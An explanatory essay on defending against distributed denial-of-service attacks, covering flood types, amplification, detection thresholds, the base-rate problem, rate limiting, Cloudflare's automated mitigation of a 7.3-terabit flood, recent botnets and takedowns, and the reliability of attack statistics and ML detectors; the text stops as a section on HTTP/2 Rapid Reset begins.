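# Defending against distributed denial-of-service attacks: monitoring, telling humans from bots, and filtering

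## What a denial-of-service attack is and the three steps of defence

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make a computer service unavailable to its users, usually by exhausting a resource the service needs. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once. The target may be a website, a game server, a bank's payment system or the network link in front of any of them. Osanaiye's doctoral thesis, *DDoS Defence for Service Availability in Cloud Computing* (2016), lists revenge, extortion, politics, commercial rivalry and the wish to show off among the attackers' motives.

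One of the earliest known attacks took the internet provider Panix offline for several days in September 1996. Osanaiye dates distributed attacks to 1999, when the attack tool Trinoo, running on about 227 machines, flooded a single computer at the University of Minnesota. The largest publicly disclosed floods have since passed 30 terabits per second.

Most of the machines that send such a flood belong to people who don't know about it. An attacker infects them with malicious software and joins them into a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The operator often sends orders through a middle layer of hijacked machines, which makes the operator harder to find. The Mirai botnet of 2016 consisted largely of poorly protected household and office devices. Attackers used it against Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses, and made Netflix and other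 large sites unreachable for several hours.

More generally, a bot is any program that sends requests without a person making each one. Whether a request comes from a bot is a separate question from whether it is hostile, although writing about DDoS defence tends to treat bots as hostile and humans as friendly. CSIAC's *What is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack?* (2025), a primer from a US defence information centre, contrasts the bots that send the flood with the "real users" whom it shuts out. Most site owners want a search engine's crawler to visit, and many pay for a program that checks every minute whether their site is up. Hostile requests can also come from people who could pass a test of being human. The hacker group Anonymous, for example, recruited volunteers over internet chat to run a program named Low Orbit Ion Cannon. According to Osanaiye, the program needed only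 the victim's address to flood the victim over the volunteer's own connection.

### What an attack uses up

Bandwidth is the simplest resource to exhaust. If 10 gigabits per second arrive at a link that carries one, the router in front of it has to drop about nine packets in ten, whoever sent them. Attackers often do this with UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send packets without first setting up a connection.

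An attack can overload packet processing before it fills the link, because routers, firewalls and operating systems do some work for every packet, however small. The classic example is the SYN flood, the type of attack that hit Panix. Under TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, two machines open a connection in three steps. The client sends a SYN ("synchronise") packet, the server replies and reserves some memory for the connection, and the client confirms. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends SYN packets repeatedly but never confirms. Each half-open connection takes up memory until it times out, and when the table of half-open connections is full, the server cannot accept new ones.

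Application-layer attacks target the work a server does to answer requests. A web request of a few hundred bytes may set off a database search that takes the server far more effort to run than the request took to send. These attacks don't need a high volume of traffic. In a "slow POST" attack, the client announces a long message and then sends it at, say, one byte every 110 seconds, on hundreds or thousands of connections at once. The server runs out of free connections while it still has bandwidth and computing power to spare.

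In cloud computing, an attack can also drain the victim's money. A customer who rents computing by the hour or by the request can have the provider add capacity automatically as demand rises, so a flood may leave the site running but increase the bill. Osanaiye describes two variants, Economic Denial of Sustainability and Fraudulent Resource Consumption, the second of which is spread over a long period. Ten extra requests a second would look unremarkable on most busy sites, but they add up to about 26 million in a month, which costs roughly $2,600 at a hundredth of a cent each.

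Human attention runs out too, and people who have checked many false alarms stop checking. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) repeats old advice that burglars should break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to Axelsson that most people would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, though he acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment for computer security.

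Defenders sort attacks more coarsely than this, by which layer of the network they target. CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US government's cybersecurity agency wrote with the FBI and a state and local information-sharing centre, lists three classes: volume attacks, protocol attacks, and application attacks. The first two are network-layer attacks, which engineers measure in bits or packets per second. An application-layer attack consists of requests that the service would normally answer, and engineers measure it in requests per second. The difference matters most when defenders try to separate hostile traffic from legitimate traffic. A web server that doesn't use UDP can safely discard every UDP packet. But a request for the home page looks the same whether a customer or a botnet sent it, so defenders have to look for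 signs of an attack in the pattern across many requests. CISA notes that attackers also combine the classes.

### Forged addresses, reflection and amplification

The machine that sends a packet fills in its source address, so an attacker who controls the machine can write any address there. This is called spoofing. The best place to catch it is at the edge of the network the packet comes from, where a router can drop any packet whose source address does not belong to that network. Networks have little incentive to install this check, because they bear the cost while others get most of the benefit.

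An attacker who spoofs a source address never receives the replies, because they go to the forged address. This does not hinder a UDP flood, and it helps a SYN flood, where the attacker does not want to complete the connection. An ordinary web request cannot be spoofed this way because it needs a finished handshake first. Application-layer attacks on websites therefore tend to come from real addresses, though these belong to hijacked machines or relays and seldom lead straight to the attacker.

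In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to many uninvolved servers and gives the victim's address as the sender, so the servers all send their replies to the victim. If the replies are larger than the requests, the attack also amplifies the traffic. For example, some time servers, which keep other computers' clocks accurate, used to answer a short command with a list of the last 600 machines that had asked them for the time. The reply was about 557 times the size of the request, so 10 megabits per second of forged requests sent more than 5.5 gigabits per second to the victim. Servers that look up website names can amplify traffic by a factor of up to 179, and one caching program, since repaired, could amplify it by a factor of about 50,000.

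In a reflected flood, the victim receives traffic from legitimate public servers, and CISA reminds defenders to consider this before they hand over a list of attacking addresses for blocking. If a company blocks every name server in such a flood, its staff may no longer be able to look up websites.

### Monitor, distinguish, filter

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat model of the systems people use to supervise AI, describes the standard defence in three steps. First, monitoring systems analyse traffic and raise an alert when they detect a possible attack. Other methods then separate benevolent traffic, "typically generated by humans", from malicious traffic, "often produced by bots". Both qualifiers are warranted, for the reasons given above. Finally, filters restrict what users, whether people or programs, can do on the network.

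Ditz and colleagues credit the three-step scheme to two reviews. *Distributed denial of service (DDoS) resilience in cloud* (Osanaiye, Choo and Dlodlo, 2016) surveys 96 publications on attacks against cloud services. *DDoS Attack Detection and Mitigation Using SDN* (Bawany, Shamsi and Salah, 2017) covers defences built on software-defined networking, in which a central program controls a network's switches and can change their rules quickly. Bawany and colleagues write of detection and mitigation, and classify existing systems by how they detect attacks. Osanaiye's thesis, which incorporates the material of the 2016 review, divides defence into detection, which includes monitoring, classification and traceback, and prevention, which includes filtering. The three-step scheme makes classification a separate step and leaves out traceback, the effort to locate the attacker. That seems a fair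 omission for anyone trying to keep a service running, since tracing an attack through a botnet usually leads to a hijacked device, such as a camera, rather than to the attacker.

Defenders have two broad methods for the middle step. They can compare traffic with the fingerprints of known attacks, which are combinations of features that earlier attacks shared. This is accurate for known attacks but useless for new ones. Or they can look for departures from normal behaviour, which can catch new attacks but will also flag a lot of harmless but unusual traffic.

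Osanaiye's technique for spotting forged addresses relies on indirect evidence from operating systems, which differ in details such as the starting value of the counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross. The defender infers the sender's operating system from an incoming packet, then probes the machine at the claimed address and infers its operating system too. If the two differ, the address is probably forged.

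### Baseline and threshold

An alarm works by comparing current traffic with a baseline, which is the usual level and pattern of traffic. CISA tells organisations to establish the baseline through regular analysis before any attack occurs. The alarm goes off when traffic differs from the baseline by a set amount, called the threshold.

If a site receives about 200 requests a second on a weekday morning, and that rate rarely varies by more than 60, its operator might set the alarm at 320. A botnet sending 50,000 requests a second would trigger it at once, but so would a popular news story that links to the site. Engineers call such a surge of genuine visitors a flash crowd, and Osanaiye gives the FIFA website during the 1998 World Cup as an example. The number of requests alone cannot distinguish a flash crowd from an attack, so the sorting step is still needed after an alarm.

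Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger attacks go unnoticed. If the threshold is 320 requests a second, an attacker who adds 60 to the site's usual 200 will never reach it. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM) can detect such an attack by adding up small deviations over time. The monitor subtracts the baseline and a small allowance from each reading, keeps a running total that never falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 30 and a limit of 300, traffic steady at 260 adds 30 to the total every second and reaches the limit in ten seconds. Osanaiye applied CUSUM to the gaps between packets instead of their number, reasoning that automated attacks can be recognised by their regularity.

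If the monitor keeps updating its baseline of normal traffic, an attacker can increase hostile traffic slowly enough for the monitor to include it in the baseline. Axelsson identified this as a general weakness of systems that learn from behaviour.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. A legitimate request flagged as hostile is called a false positive. How much damage false positives do depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of traffic that is hostile. Here is how the same detector handles a million requests on a quiet day and a million during an attack.

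| | 1% hostile | 90% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| Hostile requests blocked | 9,900 | 891,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 990,000 | 100,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| All requests blocked | 19,800 | 892,000 |
| Legitimate share of what is blocked | 50% | about 0.1% |

If a share *p* of the traffic is hostile, and a filter has detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, then the legitimate share of the traffic it blocks is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*). When *p* is small, most of the blocked traffic is legitimate, and even raising *d* to 100% hardly helps.

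A legitimate visitor has a 1% chance of being turned away in both columns, but the benefit to the operator differs. On the quiet day, the filter refuses 9,900 genuine requests to get rid of 10,000 hostile ones that the service could probably have absorbed. During the attack, it refuses 1,000 visitors, but without it all 100,000 might face an outage. This is why operators keep many filters switched off until an alarm sounds.

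Osanaiye describes a design by Dou and colleagues that, in quiet periods, only records which combinations of values normally occur in packet headers. During an attack, it scores each incoming packet against that record and discards those with low scores. CISA's advice divides the work in roughly the same way, with monitoring as preparation and traffic filtering as part of the response, although it also suggests standing rate limits and CAPTCHA tests as precautions.

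The calculation assumes that the detector performs equally well in both conditions, which may not be true. Attackers imitate ordinary traffic, so whatever the defender does to catch them is likely to flag more legitimate traffic as well.

Axelsson introduced the base-rate argument to computer security for a harder case, detecting break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that flags all 20 needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persists and that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

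A large flood is easier to detect reliably than a break-in because it raises the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is hostile. Slow attacks on a cloud customer's budget keep that share small, so a filter against them has to work with a base rate close to the one Axelsson described for intrusion detection.

### Filters

A blocklist blocks traffic that comes from listed addresses or matches a listed pattern. It works well against a few stable sources but poorly when the attacker forges addresses, because the forged address can change with every packet. It can also block legitimate users who share an address with an attacker, as is common in offices and on mobile networks. An allowlist admits only known clients, so it suits a company whose twenty branch offices connect to one server but not a shop that wants new customers.

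The crudest defence is for the internet provider to drop all traffic to the machine under attack, both legitimate and malicious, before it reaches the congested link. This makes the machine unreachable, which is what the attacker wanted, but providers do it when the flood is about to cut off other customers on the same link.

A filter's location matters as much as its rule. Osanaiye points out that the entrance to the victim's own network is the most common place for a defence because it is easy to install there, but it is generally a poor place to filter because the link leading to it may already be full. Even with a flawless filter, the server with the one-gigabit link can still lose nine tenths of its legitimate packets upstream. Somebody with more capacity than the victim has to filter large floods, which in practice means the internet provider or a specialised protection company.

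A rate limit caps how many requests one client may make in a given time. The usual mechanism is the token bucket. Each client has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. Every request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the server refuses the request or delays it. In *t* seconds a client can use up to *b* tokens already in the bucket and up to *rt* tokens added during that time, so it can send at most *b* + *rt* requests. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 2, that is 130 requests in the first minute. The bucket's size allows for the short burst of requests a browser makes when it loads a page, and the refill rate limits the client's average rate over longer periods.

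This stops a single client from sending too many requests. It does much less against a botnet, because the limit applies to each address separately. A botnet of 100,000 addresses, each held to 2 requests a second, can still send 200,000 requests a second without exceeding the limit. If every bucket starts full, the botnet can also begin with a burst of a million requests.

Suppose the server can answer 5,000 requests a second. The operator could put one bucket over the whole service and refuse everything above that rate, which would keep the server running. But if 1,000 legitimate requests a second are mixed in with the botnet's 200,000 and the bucket refuses requests at random, only about one legitimate request in 40 gets through. The operator could instead tighten the limit on each address until the whole botnet fits within 5,000 requests a second, but each address could then make only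 one request every 20 seconds, and loading a single web page can easily take dozens.

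## A 7.3-terabit flood stopped without human help, May 2025

In mid-May 2025, attackers flooded a single network address at a hosting provider, a company that rents servers to other businesses. The flood peaked at 7.3 terabits per second, more than any attack made public until then. The provider was a customer of Cloudflare, whose network receives traffic on its customers' behalf and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare's own account, *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025), software blocked the flood without human intervention or any alerts.

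The flood carried 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds. That works out at 37.4 × 8 / 45, or about 6.65 terabits per second on average, so the attackers held it near its peak almost throughout. UDP floods made up 99.996% of the traffic. The rest, 1.3 gigabytes, came from a mixture of other techniques, most of which reflect traffic off uninvolved servers. In an average second the packets went to 21,925 different ports on the one address. (A port number tells the receiving machine which of its programs a packet is for.)

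Yoachimik counted 122,145 source addresses in 161 countries. Brazil and Vietnam each supplied about a quarter of the traffic. An average of 26,855 addresses were active in any one second, each sending an average of about 248 megabits per second. The average address was active for about ten of the attack's 45 seconds and sent about 306 megabytes, or 54 megabits per second averaged over the whole attack.

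Some of these addresses may be forged, since a UDP flood works without replies, but large-scale forgery seems unlikely. At 1,000 bytes a packet, the flood would have contained over 800 million packets a second, and a botnet that made up a new address for each one would have produced far more than 122,145 addresses.

A flood from this many sources is hard to block by address. If the operator had limited each address to one megabit per second, low enough to disrupt a video call, the 26,855 active addresses would still have delivered about 27 gigabits per second, nearly three times the capacity of a 10-gigabit link. A blocklist can include an address only after the defender has seen it. After the first second, a list would have held roughly a fifth of the addresses that eventually took part. Blocking Brazil and Vietnam outright would have shut out every customer there and still let through more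 than three terabits per second of attack traffic.

A list of addresses compiled during one attack might still help in the next, but it goes out of date quickly. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), a briefing on a larger botnet discussed below, found that 74% of its attacking addresses were active for two days or less. Turnover later slowed. Over ten days in early October 2025, the share of traffic from addresses that had attacked before rose from 43% to nearly 87%, so a list refreshed daily would have caught most of the traffic, at least for a while.

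### From anycast to an expiring rule

Cloudflare filtered the packets mainly by the features they shared, regardless of where they came from. To do this, it first had to receive 6.65 terabits per second without filling its links.

It does this with anycast. An ordinary internet address leads to one place, but under anycast many data centres announce the same address, and routers deliver each packet to the closest one. In *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, Arora, Bohrer and colleagues give the example of packets from a hijacked video recorder in Dallas going to a server in Dallas, while those from a hijacked webcam in London go to London. The May 2025 flood reached 477 data centres. An equal split would have given each about 14 gigabits per second.

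The real split cannot have been equal, because a quarter of the traffic, roughly 1.7 terabits per second, came from Brazil. Arora and colleagues give two reasons to think the local data centres can cope. First, Cloudflare builds larger data centres where more people live, which is also where hijacked household devices are found. Second, websites send out much more data than they receive, while the links have equal capacity in both directions, so there is usually spare incoming capacity. The first reason would be weaker against a botnet of hijacked cloud servers, which are concentrated in far fewer places. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, lists such servers among the causes of more intense attacks.

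Inside a data centre, a load balancer spreads the packets over many servers, and each server must examine its share using little processing time. Normally a packet passes through several layers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, before any program reads it. Cloudflare runs a small program at the earliest point in the kernel, just after the packet leaves the network card. This program copies a sample of the packets to a second program, dosd ("denial of service daemon"), for analysis. The sampled fields include source and destination addresses, ports, protocol and flags.

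Sampling is enough to detect a flood because a flood contains so many packets. If a server receives a million packets a second and samples one in 1,000, a pattern that accounts for 90% of the traffic will appear in about 900 of the 1,000 samples taken each second. Sampling may miss an attack that consists of a few carefully chosen packets.

Dosd looks for values that many suspicious packets share and combines them in different ways to form candidate fingerprints. There are too many possible combinations to count them all, so dosd uses a streaming algorithm, which reads each sample once and keeps running counts in limited memory. When the number of matches for the leading fingerprint passes a threshold, dosd turns that fingerprint into a rule that drops every matching packet. The rule runs at the same early point in the kernel, where dropping a packet takes very little computing.

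The servers also send their leading fingerprints to one another, first within the data centre and then worldwide. A server in a quiet location can therefore recognise the flood before much of it has arrived. Presumably a badly chosen fingerprint could spread the same way. When the attack ends, the rule times out and the system deletes it, so it stops dropping legitimate packets that happen to match.

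Dosd works in a slightly different order from the alarm, sorting and filtering that Ditz and colleagues describe. It sorts traffic all the time instead of waiting for an alarm about total traffic, and it raises the alarm when the count for one fingerprint gets too high.

### Broad and narrow fingerprints

Much depends on which candidate the software picks. In an invented example, a server samples 10,000 packets bound for one customer in one second. The flood accounts for 9,500 of them. The rest are legitimate, with 400 UDP packets from an online game and 100 TCP packets from ordinary web traffic.

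| Fingerprint | Matches in a normal second | Flood packets dropped | Legitimate packets dropped | Flood packets let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any UDP packet | 400 | 9,500 | 400 | 0 |
| UDP, 1,400 bytes long | 10 | 9,300 | 10 | 200 |
| UDP, 1,400 bytes long, from port 4000 | 0 | 1,900 | 0 | 7,600 |

The broadest fingerprint blocks the whole flood, but it also blocks all the game traffic. The narrowest lets 80% of the flood through, though it blocks no game packets. Most operators would choose the middle one, which blocks 98% of the flood and ten game packets.

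However, the software has only the total matches for each fingerprint (9,900, 9,310 and 1,900) and cannot tell which packets are hostile. If it chose the fingerprint with the most matches, it would pick the broadest and shut down the game. One solution is to compare each fingerprint's count with its count in a normal second. Matches for "any UDP packet" have risen about 25-fold, while matches for the middle fingerprint have risen more than 900-fold, which is a much stronger sign that this fingerprint describes the flood.

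Yoachimik writes that dosd searches for the most accurate fingerprint, but also that it selects the one with the most hits. These statements can both be true only if dosd first removes candidates that are too broad. Arora and colleagues call dosd's rules the company's "secret sauce", so outsiders cannot check how it does this.

A narrower fingerprint also makes normal traffic less likely to reach the threshold. Suppose a rule takes effect at 1,000 matches per second. On a busy evening, the game's traffic might triple to 1,200 packets per second, and a rule against all UDP would then cut off players even though there was no attack. Normal traffic matching the middle fingerprint would have to grow a hundredfold to reach the same threshold.

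Attackers know that defenders look for shared features, so they try to remove them. The Aisuru botnet randomised source ports, checksums, option fields and the counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross. If the flood in the example had also varied its packet lengths, the middle fingerprint would have been useless. The defender would have had to choose between a rule that makes the game unplayable and many narrow rules that each catch a small part of the flood.

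For this case, Cloudflare recommends an allowlist that admits only the protocols and ports on which the customer expects traffic and drops everything else. That would have worked well against the May 2025 flood. Spread evenly over 21,925 ports, 6.65 terabits per second comes to about 300 megabits per second on each, so a customer that used a single UDP port could have discarded nearly all of it. A hosting provider would struggle to write such a list because its tenants run whatever software they like.

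### Filtering upstream, and what happens to legitimate UDP

A filter on the hosting provider's own premises could not have kept the link from filling, because traffic crosses the link before it reaches the filter. This is true of any flood larger than the victim's link. Even a 100-gigabit link would have let through only about 1.5% of the packets. According to Arora and colleagues, someone downstream of a full link can get a bigger link, move the good traffic to another one, or ask the upstream network to stop sending some of the traffic. Nobody could arrange any of these in 45 seconds. The hosting provider had arranged beforehand for Cloudflare to announce the provider's address from Cloudflare's network, so the traffic reached Cloudflare first.

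Few companies can offer this. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, put its network capacity at 500 terabits per second. Kerner (2026), in *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*, reports that Netscout, another protection company, roughly doubled its filtering capacity to 33 terabits per second in July 2026. The largest known attack would use about 95% of that. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) notes that concentrating online services on a few very large networks has given some protection against such attacks, but has also strengthened the market hold of the companies that run those networks.

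Upstream filters can still drop legitimate packets. Internet calls, video meetings, online games and many virtual private networks use UDP because it avoids the delays of setting up connections and resending lost data. This also makes them vulnerable when a filter drops their packets. Losing a few packets makes a web page load late, but a call ends if it loses all its packets for 45 seconds.

Yoachimik warns that aggressive filtering of UDP can disrupt these services, and recommends that operators first find out which ones they use and then set limits that account for normal traffic. An old service that answers every message with a quotation of the day has no modern users, so operators can block its port without disrupting anyone. But blocking the port for clock synchronisation too widely could leave computers with the wrong time.

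Yoachimik reports no incidents among legitimate users in May 2025, but gives no count of legitimate packets dropped. An overall accuracy figure would not show whether legitimate traffic got through either. If the customer's normal traffic was 10 gigabits per second (an invented figure), it made up about 0.15% of everything that arrived, so a filter that dropped all traffic would have classified 99.85% of it correctly. This is the base-rate problem again, and avoiding it requires measuring the share of legitimate packets that got through.

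### Larger floods and the botnets behind them

Larger attacks broke the May 2025 record before the end of the year. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes a UDP flood of 29.7 terabits per second from the Aisuru botnet. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists a new record of 31.4 terabits per second, set by an attack that lasted 35 seconds in November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). No larger attack had become public by early December 2026.

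Aisuru consisted of home routers, internet-connected cameras, video recorders and some rented cloud machines. Its distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The traffic was heavy enough to disrupt American internet providers that carried it but were not the target.

Kimwolf, a botnet that The Hacker News treats together with Aisuru, instead relied heavily on residential proxies to get into homes. These services relay customers' traffic through household connections, often without the household's knowledge. Kimwolf's operators tunnelled through them to reach devices inside home networks, mostly cheap Android television boxes. According to The Hacker News, they captured more than two million Android devices. In January 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, one of the proxy networks involved.

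On 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. U.S. authorities seized domains and virtual servers that the operators used to send commands. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, and court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru alone. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

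It is hard to say whether this reduced the number of very large attacks. Cloudflare's counts imply 130 network-layer attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) offers the takedown as a possible reason for the latest fall. The timing fits poorly, because the operation took place near the end of the first quarter and the number of these attacks then rose sixfold before it fell. The third-quarter count is still almost double the first-quarter count, and most of the first quarter preceded the takedown.

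Earlier operations give little reason to expect a lasting effect. Hiesgen and colleagues studied reflection attacks around two takedowns of attack-for-hire websites, in December 2022 and May 2023, and found no lasting decline. Taking down a botnet removes its control servers, but the infected cameras and television boxes remain online, often with the same flaws, where another operator can find them. Cloudflare has already identified new botnet variants, which it calls Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

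Smaller attacks have meanwhile become much more common. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 98% stayed below one gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Including the 23.2 million in the first half, Cloudflare counted 41.4 million attacks in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 34.4 million in all of 2025.

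### Can a person react in time?

Yoachimik and Pacheco of Cloudflare wrote that 89% of network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2025 ended in under ten minutes, which is "too fast for any human or on-demand service to react". Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026 makes the same claim about any attack lasting between half a minute and ten minutes.

The claim is clearly right for the May 2025 flood. An engineer would have had 45 seconds to notice an alert, understand it, choose a fingerprint and install a rule on servers around the world. Aisuru's attacks typically reached full strength almost at once and stayed there for 30 to 70 seconds.

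A ten-minute attack leaves more time to respond. An engineer on duty who sees an alert after one minute may have several minutes left, which is probably too little to work out a new defence but enough to switch on one that a colleague prepared earlier. The ten-minute figure groups attacks of this length with shorter ones.

It also leaves out the long attacks. If 96% of 18.2 million attacks ended within ten minutes, about 730,000 did not, or nearly 8,000 a day. One of them, a Mirai-type attack in August 2026, lasted 49.7 hours, which gave people ample time to respond. Short attacks also often belong to longer campaigns. Yoachimik mentions a campaign of 13.5 million attacks in January and February 2025. Nobody could respond by hand to each of those, but engineers could study the first few thousand and adjust the filters for the rest.

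Cloudflare has a commercial reason to favour the strong version of the claim, since it sells always-on protection and competes with services that customers activate when an attack begins. Figures from Netscout, which also sells protection, support the general direction. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) uses them to report that attacks lasting a minute or less have roughly doubled as a share of all attacks since late 2023.

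The evidence seems to support a narrower claim, that floods lasting about a minute need automatic filters already in the path of the traffic. People still do much of the work in advance. Cloudflare's engineers wrote the rules that dosd uses to identify suspicious packets, and customers can partly adjust them. The Aisuru briefing reminds large customers to check that their filters are set to "Block" rather than "Log", since a filter set to "Log" records an attack but lets it through.

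Yoachimik presents the absence of alerts as a success, and it did let engineers sleep through the attack. But if the software also dropped a few thousand calls, nothing prompted anyone at Cloudflare to look for them.

### How far to trust the numbers

Almost everything above is Cloudflare's description of its own product. The size of the flood is probably the most reliable part, because network operators routinely count incoming bits and Yoachimik's figures for volume, duration and peak are consistent with one another. The later records have some outside support. The U.S. Justice Department also mentions attacks of about 30 terabits per second, though it thanks Cloudflare among the companies that assisted the investigation.

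Other details are less certain. Cloudflare's briefing on Aisuru dates the 29.7-terabit attack to 31 October 2025 in one place and to about 6 October in another, while Yoachimik and Pacheco include it in a quarter that ended on 30 September. The briefing estimates the botnet at 500,000 machines, and Yoachimik and Pacheco at one to four million. The definition of "hyper-volumetric" also varies. The company's report on the first half of 2026 applies it to any attack that passes a limit for bits, packets or requests per second, while the third-quarter report applies it to network-layer attacks above one terabit per second. The 1,824 hyper-volumetric attacks of late 2025 are therefore not directly comparable with the 251 of the third quarter of 2026.

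Attack counts also differ between companies. Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, while Cloudflare reported 23.2 million on the network layer alone. In September 2026, Woollacott wrote that attack numbers might be dwindling, while Cloudflare's were rising steeply. Each company watches different networks and has its own rule for whether a burst of traffic counts as an attack, and whether it counts as one or two.

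Hiesgen and colleagues studied how much such observers agree. They first read 24 industry reports, mostly about 2022, and found that even the most detailed did not explain clearly how the company had identified attacks. Some companies selected the numbers that made the threat look worst. The researchers, some of whom worked at Netscout and Akamai, then compared ten data sets from seven observatories, covering 2019 to mid-2023.

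Two of the observatories were network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused internet addresses. When an attacker forges random source addresses, the victim's replies go to those addresses, and some land in the unused block. Two more were honeypots, machines that pose as servers useful for reflection and record the attackers who try to use them. The remaining three were Netscout, Akamai and a European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Each of these three supplied one series for reflection attacks and one for direct attacks, in which the botnet sends packets straight to the victim. The researchers expressed each weekly count relative to the median of that series' first 15 weeks so that the companies could keep their absolute numbers private.

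The observatories' trends agreed only loosely. Direct attacks rose over the whole period at four of the five observatories that could detect them and fell slightly at Akamai. All five series for reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, but no two followed the same pattern throughout. Netscout's weekly counts of direct attacks had rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.39 with those from the telescopes and the exchange. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sources ranked the weeks in the same order.

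Overlap between targets was even lower. The four academic observatories recorded 28.5 million distinct targets, each defined as one address on one day, and only 0.55% of them appeared at all four. The overlap is low partly because telescopes detect floods with randomly forged addresses and honeypots detect reflection, so a target appears at all four only if attackers used both methods against it on the same day. The two honeypots are a fairer comparison because they detect the same kind of attack, and each missed more than 40% of the targets that the other recorded.

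Cloudflare supplied none of the ten data sets, so the study does not directly test the company's figures, but it does show why outsiders would struggle to do so. A telescope would have picked up little of the May 2025 flood if, as seems likely, most of the source addresses were real. A honeypot would have recorded at most the tiny part that used reflection. Only the networks that carried the traffic could have measured the flood.

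The filter's accuracy is harder to establish than the flood's size because nobody has an independent record of which traffic was hostile. Hiesgen and colleagues conclude that without such ground truth, it is impossible to estimate confidently how accurately anyone detects these attacks. Cloudflare's figure of 18.2 million counts the times its software acted against traffic it had classified as an attack. That count includes any genuine traffic the software misclassified and omits any attacks it missed, so the total could be large even if the software made many errors of both kinds.

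The filter may miss some attack traffic. In *The New Botnet Era*, a talk for network operators based on Netscout's data, Meinders (2026) argued that the main danger now comes from small, tailored components of an attack, which knock servers offline while staying below the level that many defences can detect. A customer could partly measure false positives by sending marked test traffic through the filter during an attack and counting how much arrives.

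### Detectors trained on published traffic

Because ground truth is missing, researchers often create their own. They build a test network, launch attacks on it, record all the traffic and label each piece, since they know which parts they sent as attacks. Others then train machine-learning detectors on the published recordings. These detectors often get near-perfect scores in the resulting papers, but they are tested on traffic recorded on the same network as the training data.

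*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) tested how well a detector for botnets of household and office devices works on a network it wasn't trained on. The study combined five published data sets and measured results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. The detector scored 0.83 when its training included all five data sets. When the researchers left one data set out of the training and tested on it, the average score fell to 0.56. A detector with that score might, for example, miss 44% of attacks while 44% of its alarms were false.

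Part of the fall comes from the test's design. The detector has a component that represents the data set a sample comes from. For the data set left out, this component kept its random starting values and added noise, so the score of 0.56 somewhat understates the detector's performance. But other detectors show the same weakness on easier tests. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), performance dropped sharply when the researchers trained on one data set and tested on another, even though the two came from successive years and shared the same features and types of attack.

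A detector can score well in the laboratory by learning a coincidence in the data. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which detectors achieved high accuracy on a widely used data set from the destination port alone, because the attacks in that data set happened to go to particular ports. Relying on the port would not have helped against the May 2025 flood, which hit more than 20,000 ports every second.

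Dosd avoids this problem because it derives each fingerprint from the flood in progress, so the flood doesn't have to resemble an old recording. Cloudflare uses machine learning elsewhere in its defence, and many smaller operators buy or build detectors that depend on it entirely. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* recommends retraining such a detector on samples from the network where it will run, or adding components that help it adapt. Retraining requires labelled examples of attacks on that network, which an operator that has seldom been attacked is unlikely to have.

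## HTTP/2 Rapid Reset: attacks made of valid web requests

From late August 2023, attackers flooded several large web companies by sending ordinary web requests and then cancelling them, a method engineers called Rapid Reset. Both steps are valid under HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages, so no single message could be recognized as hostile. In the May 2025 flood, by contrast, hostile packets shared features that a filter could match. Google measured the Rapid Reset attack at a peak of 398 million requests per second, more than eight times its previous record.

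### Streams, the cap and cancellation

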